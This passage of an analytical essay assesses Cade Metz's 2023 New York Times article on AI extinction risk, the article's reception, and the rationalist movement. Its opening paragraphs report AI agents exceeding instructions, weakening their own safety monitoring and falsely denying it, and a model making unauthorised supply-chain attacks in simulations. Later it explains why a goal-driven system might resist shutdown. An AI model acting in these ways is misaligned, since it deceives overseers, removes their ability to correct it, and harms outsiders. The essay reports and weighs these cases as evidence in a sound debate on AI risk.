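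By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). A few days later the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

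In 2023 the best-known example of an agent misbehaving was the Captcha story, in which researchers had supplied the plan, the money and a hint. By 2026 agents were exceeding their instructions in ordinary use, and outsiders bore some of the consequences. This is good evidence for step 3 of the scenario, in which some agents are misaligned. The cases involving safety monitoring are some evidence for step 4. Carlsmith had predicted roughly this kind of warning shot from systems too weak to take over.

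Nineteen cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and a company that looks harder will find more. Controlled tests are better for comparing models. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that others rely on. It made them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These were simulations, but the comparison does not support the hope that agents will stop behaving this way just by becoming more capable.

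None of this is evidence that AI will kill everyone. An agent that treats a barrier as one more obstacle to finishing its task is dangerous, but it doesn't need to have a plan beyond the task. By contrast, the agent in the shutdown example had to think weeks ahead about how to stay in operation. To reach step 5, agents would have to permanently prevent people from correcting them, and in these cases people found out what had happened and could respond. Step 6 would also require a reason and the means to kill on an enormous scale, and a breach of a health insurance portal is evidence of neither. The three-month delay before the Australian government learned of the breach is a more immediate worry, because people can't correct an agent if nobody tells them what it has done.

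### Bengio's "one, two, five years"

Bengio told Metz three and a half years ago that he could not rule out a catastrophe in "one, two, five years". The first two dates, June 2024 and June 2025, passed without one.

This does not refute Bengio, who had made no prediction, and it is fairly weak evidence even against people who were more worried than he was. Suppose that in June 2023 one person gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by December 2026, and another gave 1 per cent. The first gave a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe and the second gave 99 per cent, so the absence of one favours the second person by only 1.1 to 1. It would be strong evidence against someone who had been almost certain of an early disaster, but nobody Metz quoted had said anything like that.

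Bengio also worried that AI might "pass some point where things get catastrophic". People might not notice when that happened. If agents became too embedded in the economy to switch off, as Aguirre feared, daily life could go on as normal for some time. The last of Bengio's dates, five years after the article, falls in June 2028.

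## How was the article received, and was it fair?

The article seems to have drawn little direct response. At least one newspaper abroad, the Oman Observer, reprinted it. Three readers commented in one short forum thread, mostly blaming people rather than AI. One thought billionaires could wreck civilisation without AI. Another wrote that the trouble with AI, as with nuclear weapons, is human decisions, and the third worried about people blindly following a machine's answers. Zvi Mowshowitz did not mention the article in his long weekly review of AI news on 15 June. Dharna and colleagues criticised Metz three years later, but only for how he told the Captcha story.

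The New York Times printed the letters in *Are the Warnings About A.I. Overblown?* (2023) nine days before Metz's article, in response to Roose's front-page report, so they were not reactions to Metz. They still give an idea of what the paper's readers were thinking. One pointed out that a person can pull out the power cord, an objection Metz's article addressed with Aguirre's remark about the S&P 500. Another asked what anyone was supposed to do with such a warning, and compared the signatories to Icarus recommending sunscreen. Metz did not answer her question, since his article did not discuss remedies.

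### Metz on the radio

On 15 June Metz discussed the fears again with Terry Gross in *Flawed chatbot or threat to society?*, an episode of the American public radio programme Fresh Air. He was more dismissive than he had been in print. Before explaining the danger, he asked listeners to consider "the mindset of the people who are saying this". He said people in the tech industry "tend to live in the future", and people in AI even more so. He called the fears "completely hypothetical and down the road", and later placed Leahy's examples in "the distant future". But Bengio had told him there was too much uncertainty to rule out the danger even within a year.

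"Hypothetical" may have been Metz's own word. Etzioni says in the article that it was a polite way of putting what he thought, which sounds like a reply to someone who had just used it.

The philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers dismissals of this kind. Price argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Every disaster that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, so calling one "hypothetical" doesn't settle much without some idea of the odds. Metz's article gave no odds, although Carlsmith's estimates were public. Price's principle needs them too, because without them it is open to Etzioni's complaint about Pascal's wager.

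Metz explained the worry better on the radio than he had in the article. In print he said that AI systems might resist being shut down, but didn't say why. He told Gross that a system with a goal can't reach it once somebody turns it off, "and so it's going to resist". He also explained that progress might be quick because a system that learns from data can improve much faster than the software engineers used to build rule by rule. He called this "part of the concern here" as well as part of the promise.

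In the interview, which ran for more than 50 minutes, Metz talked about harms that the article left out: bias against women and people of colour, disinformation, autonomous weapons, and threats to the jobs of translators and paralegals. He also described a race between Google and Microsoft, driven "in the end, because of money". So he knew about the other concerns, and probably left them out because his headline was about extinction and he had only about a thousand words.

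### Three worried voices and a doubtful narrator

Metz's own wording leaned towards doubt. Besides "Cassandras", he wrote of "worriers" and "a community of believers", and this tone roughly offsets his quoting three people who were worried. That balance doesn't help a reader judge who is right, because the article quoted the worried side more but left out its best arguments, and it quoted a joke from Etzioni rather than an argument.

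The article omits the critics who cared most about present harms. Leaving out their list of harms was defensible in an article about extinction, but leaving out their explanation of the warnings is harder to defend, because Metz had asked why the people who knew most about AI were so worried. The Columbia Journalism Review had just reported one answer, that industry leaders were exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Metz wrote about the signatories' ideology but not their commercial interests. The charge of exaggeration may be wrong, and it fits Hinton badly because he had left Google, but Metz should have included it.

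The press as a whole did not neglect present harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage in six regions, found societal risks in 50.9 per cent of its North American sample and existential risks in 6.7 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 9 per cent of its European sample.

Two other explainers from that summer show what Metz could have done with the same question. Boyle (2023) wrote one of them, *Will AI really destroy humanity?*, for the French news agency AFP, published on 27 June. It covers four scenarios: the paper clip factory, killer robots, AI-designed poisons, and a slow end in which machines overtake humans. The poisons scenario explains how large numbers of people could die, which Metz's article does not. Boyle described scientists who changed the aim of their drug-discovery AI and got 40,000 potentially poisonous molecules in under six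 hours.

The sceptics in Metz's article also gave reasons. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin could imagine AI helping someone spread anthrax faster, but told him this was "not an existential threat" and "just a horrible, awful weapon". Kerstin Dautenhahn, a robotics expert, thought AI was unlikely to give machines a desire to kill everyone.

In other ways Metz's article is better. Metz examined how far AutoGPT had got, while Boyle wrote that the dangerous machines did not exist yet and left imagining them to philosophy and science fiction. Boyle also said that large language models like GPT-3 were good at inventing chemical agents, but the experiment he described used a specialised drug-discovery system. Like Metz, Boyle discussed where the ideas came from. He told readers that Bostrom had apologised for a racist message from the 1990s, which has no bearing on whether the paper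 clip argument works.

For *Five ways AI might destroy the world*, published in the Guardian on 7 July, Rose (2023) asked five researchers to describe what could go wrong. One argued that humans had already wiped out many less intelligent species and should expect the same if they became the less intelligent one. Metz had complained that the warnings were light on details, but Rose got details by asking the researchers for them.

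### Was it one movement, and did it help to create the AI companies?

Metz wrote that Yudkowsky's posts had produced a single community, "called rationalists or effective altruists", but these are two movements. The rationalists formed around *The Sequences*, essays on clear thinking that Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and their movement owes at least as much to Oxford philosophers concerned with global poverty as to Yudkowsky.

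Metz later drew the distinction himself in *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (New York Times, 2025), which describes two "tightly entwined" movements whose members often belong to both. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a creator of Skype, helped steer effective altruism towards AI. The shorthand in the 2023 article is therefore a tolerable description of people who worry about AI, but a poor one of effective altruists who give to malaria charities.

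Metz also credits Yudkowsky and his essays with "key roles in the creation" of OpenAI and DeepMind. There is good evidence that Yudkowsky played a role in DeepMind's creation, though more as a go-between than as a writer. In 2010 he introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, which helped them get started, and Google bought the company less than four years later for $650 million. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and had at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI.

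The best evidence about OpenAI comes from Sam Altman, who as a founder was in a position to know. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reproduced a tweet from that February in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human brain can) and was "critical in the decision to start openai". But the tweet was partly a taunt, since it credited Yudkowsky with speeding up the technology he wanted to stop. "Key roles" is a fair summary of this evidence, but "creation" makes Yudkowsky sound more like a founder than he was.

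Metz called the two organisations behind the open letters "closely tied to this movement" but did not say how. Tallinn, whom Metz's 2025 article lists among the movements' biggest funders, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder also on that list, was the main backer of Open Philanthropy, which gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022. Metz's description was accurate, but a sentence about funding would have let readers judge it for themselves.

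### Does it matter where an idea came from?

The origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. If Yudkowsky had never written about A.I., an agent with a long-term goal would still have the same reason to avoid being switched off. Price quoted critics who said that talk of existential risk sounded "closer to a religion than research". Even if that describes some of the people who worry about the risk well, it doesn't show that there is a mistake in the argument.

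But most newspaper readers can't check the argument and have to decide whom to trust. Schneier (2023), in *AI Risks*, suggested looking at who is speaking and in what terms, because the rival camps describe AI differently and have different motives. This applies to Price too, and a reader may reasonably want to know that he had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

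Background can also mislead. Judging people by their signatures, for example, would wrongly put Schneier among those who feared extinction. The movement doesn't explain everyone's views either, since Hinton and Bengio had made their careers in mainstream computer science.

Metz was right to include the background, but wrong to give it for only one side and to leave it until last. He wrote early on that Aguirre had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, but mentioned that the institute was close to the movement only near the end, long after quoting him. He didn't say who paid for Etzioni's institute. He also explained the worried people's history more fully than their reasoning, so readers had little besides that history to judge them by.

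### Why many rationalists already distrusted Metz

In 2020 Metz was reporting on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists and people in the tech industry. Its author, a psychiatrist, explained in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had written under his first and middle names, Scott Alexander, to stay anonymous. He deleted the blog when Metz would not promise to leave out his surname. The Times printed the surname in February 2021 in "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

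The grievance was about Charles Murray as well as Alexander's surname. Metz had written that Alexander "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and that Murray had proposed a link between race and IQ. The post was about whether anti-poverty programmes work. The blogger Zack Davis raised the passage with Metz in a March 2024 interview, published as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, and called it guilt by association. Metz replied that the passage was true and that Alexander and his community often discussed such subjects. On the surname, he said he had found it in less than five minutes and that Alexander was too influential to write about anonymously.

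Davis has the stronger argument about Murray. Even an accurate statement can lead readers to believe something it doesn't establish, and most people would have taken this one to be about race. The dispute over the name is closer, because a newspaper has good reasons not to hide what anyone can look up, but a psychiatrist can reasonably object to his patients finding his blog.

Some people stopped talking to Metz. In *On standing up sans backbone*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson first said that he would keep working with him, then changed his mind and decided that even helping with an article on quantum computing would reward bad journalism. Davis's friends told him that it was fine to talk to journalists other than Metz. Such advice may be one reason the 2023 article describes the movement without quoting anyone on its behalf, but it is not evidence that the article got the facts wrong.

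### From "believers" to "techno-religion"

Metz's 2023 article used little religious language beyond the word "believers", but such language shaped the whole of an article he wrote in August 2025. He described Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists meet, as a "temple", and compared the weekly reading group there to Bible study. He quoted a theology professor on ritual and a Harvard chaplain who thought the movement was close to being a cult. He also quoted an AI researcher who had spent a summer there and said the community welcomed outsiders. The following month the Times ran another writer's profile of Yudkowsky, *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), which compared him to "a doomsday preacher".

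When Davis interviewed Metz again on 12 August 2025, he asked why the article had called the movement's concerns about AI "near-religious" instead of just "concerns". Metz said that people in the community used stronger language themselves. He also said that nobody knew how to get from existing technology to something that could destroy humanity, and that readers needed to understand this gap, which he called "a leap of faith". Davis accepted that there was a gap, but objected that an uncertain argument is not the same as faith, and that the sceptics were making uncertain arguments too.

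Davis cited the seven-month doubling that METR had measured as an example of evidence. Metz answered that METR had also found that AI slowed programmers down, which was a good point, because doing well on tests is different from being useful at work. He added that trends sometimes stop, and he mistakenly called these trends "logarithmic" and "not exponential". Anything that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, and it looks like a straight line only when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Progress also didn't stop, as METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic shows.

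Metz was by then working on a book about the movement, and kept meeting its members and former members. Davis published emails from August 2025 and the transcript of a conversation that October in *Conversation Among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. In one email, Davis argued that people can put a probability on something that has never happened, much as forecasters do with the weather, and then check how accurate their predictions were. Predictions made with 70 per cent confidence should come true about seven times in ten.

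In October Metz said that a machine could obviously do great harm, but that a brick could just as obviously fall on his head when he leaves the house. Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the probabilities were different. When Metz asked him to explain, Vassar said that nobody could explain what was obvious to a child. Taylor, a former researcher at the institute, tried to explain, starting with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI escapes because its maker told it to.
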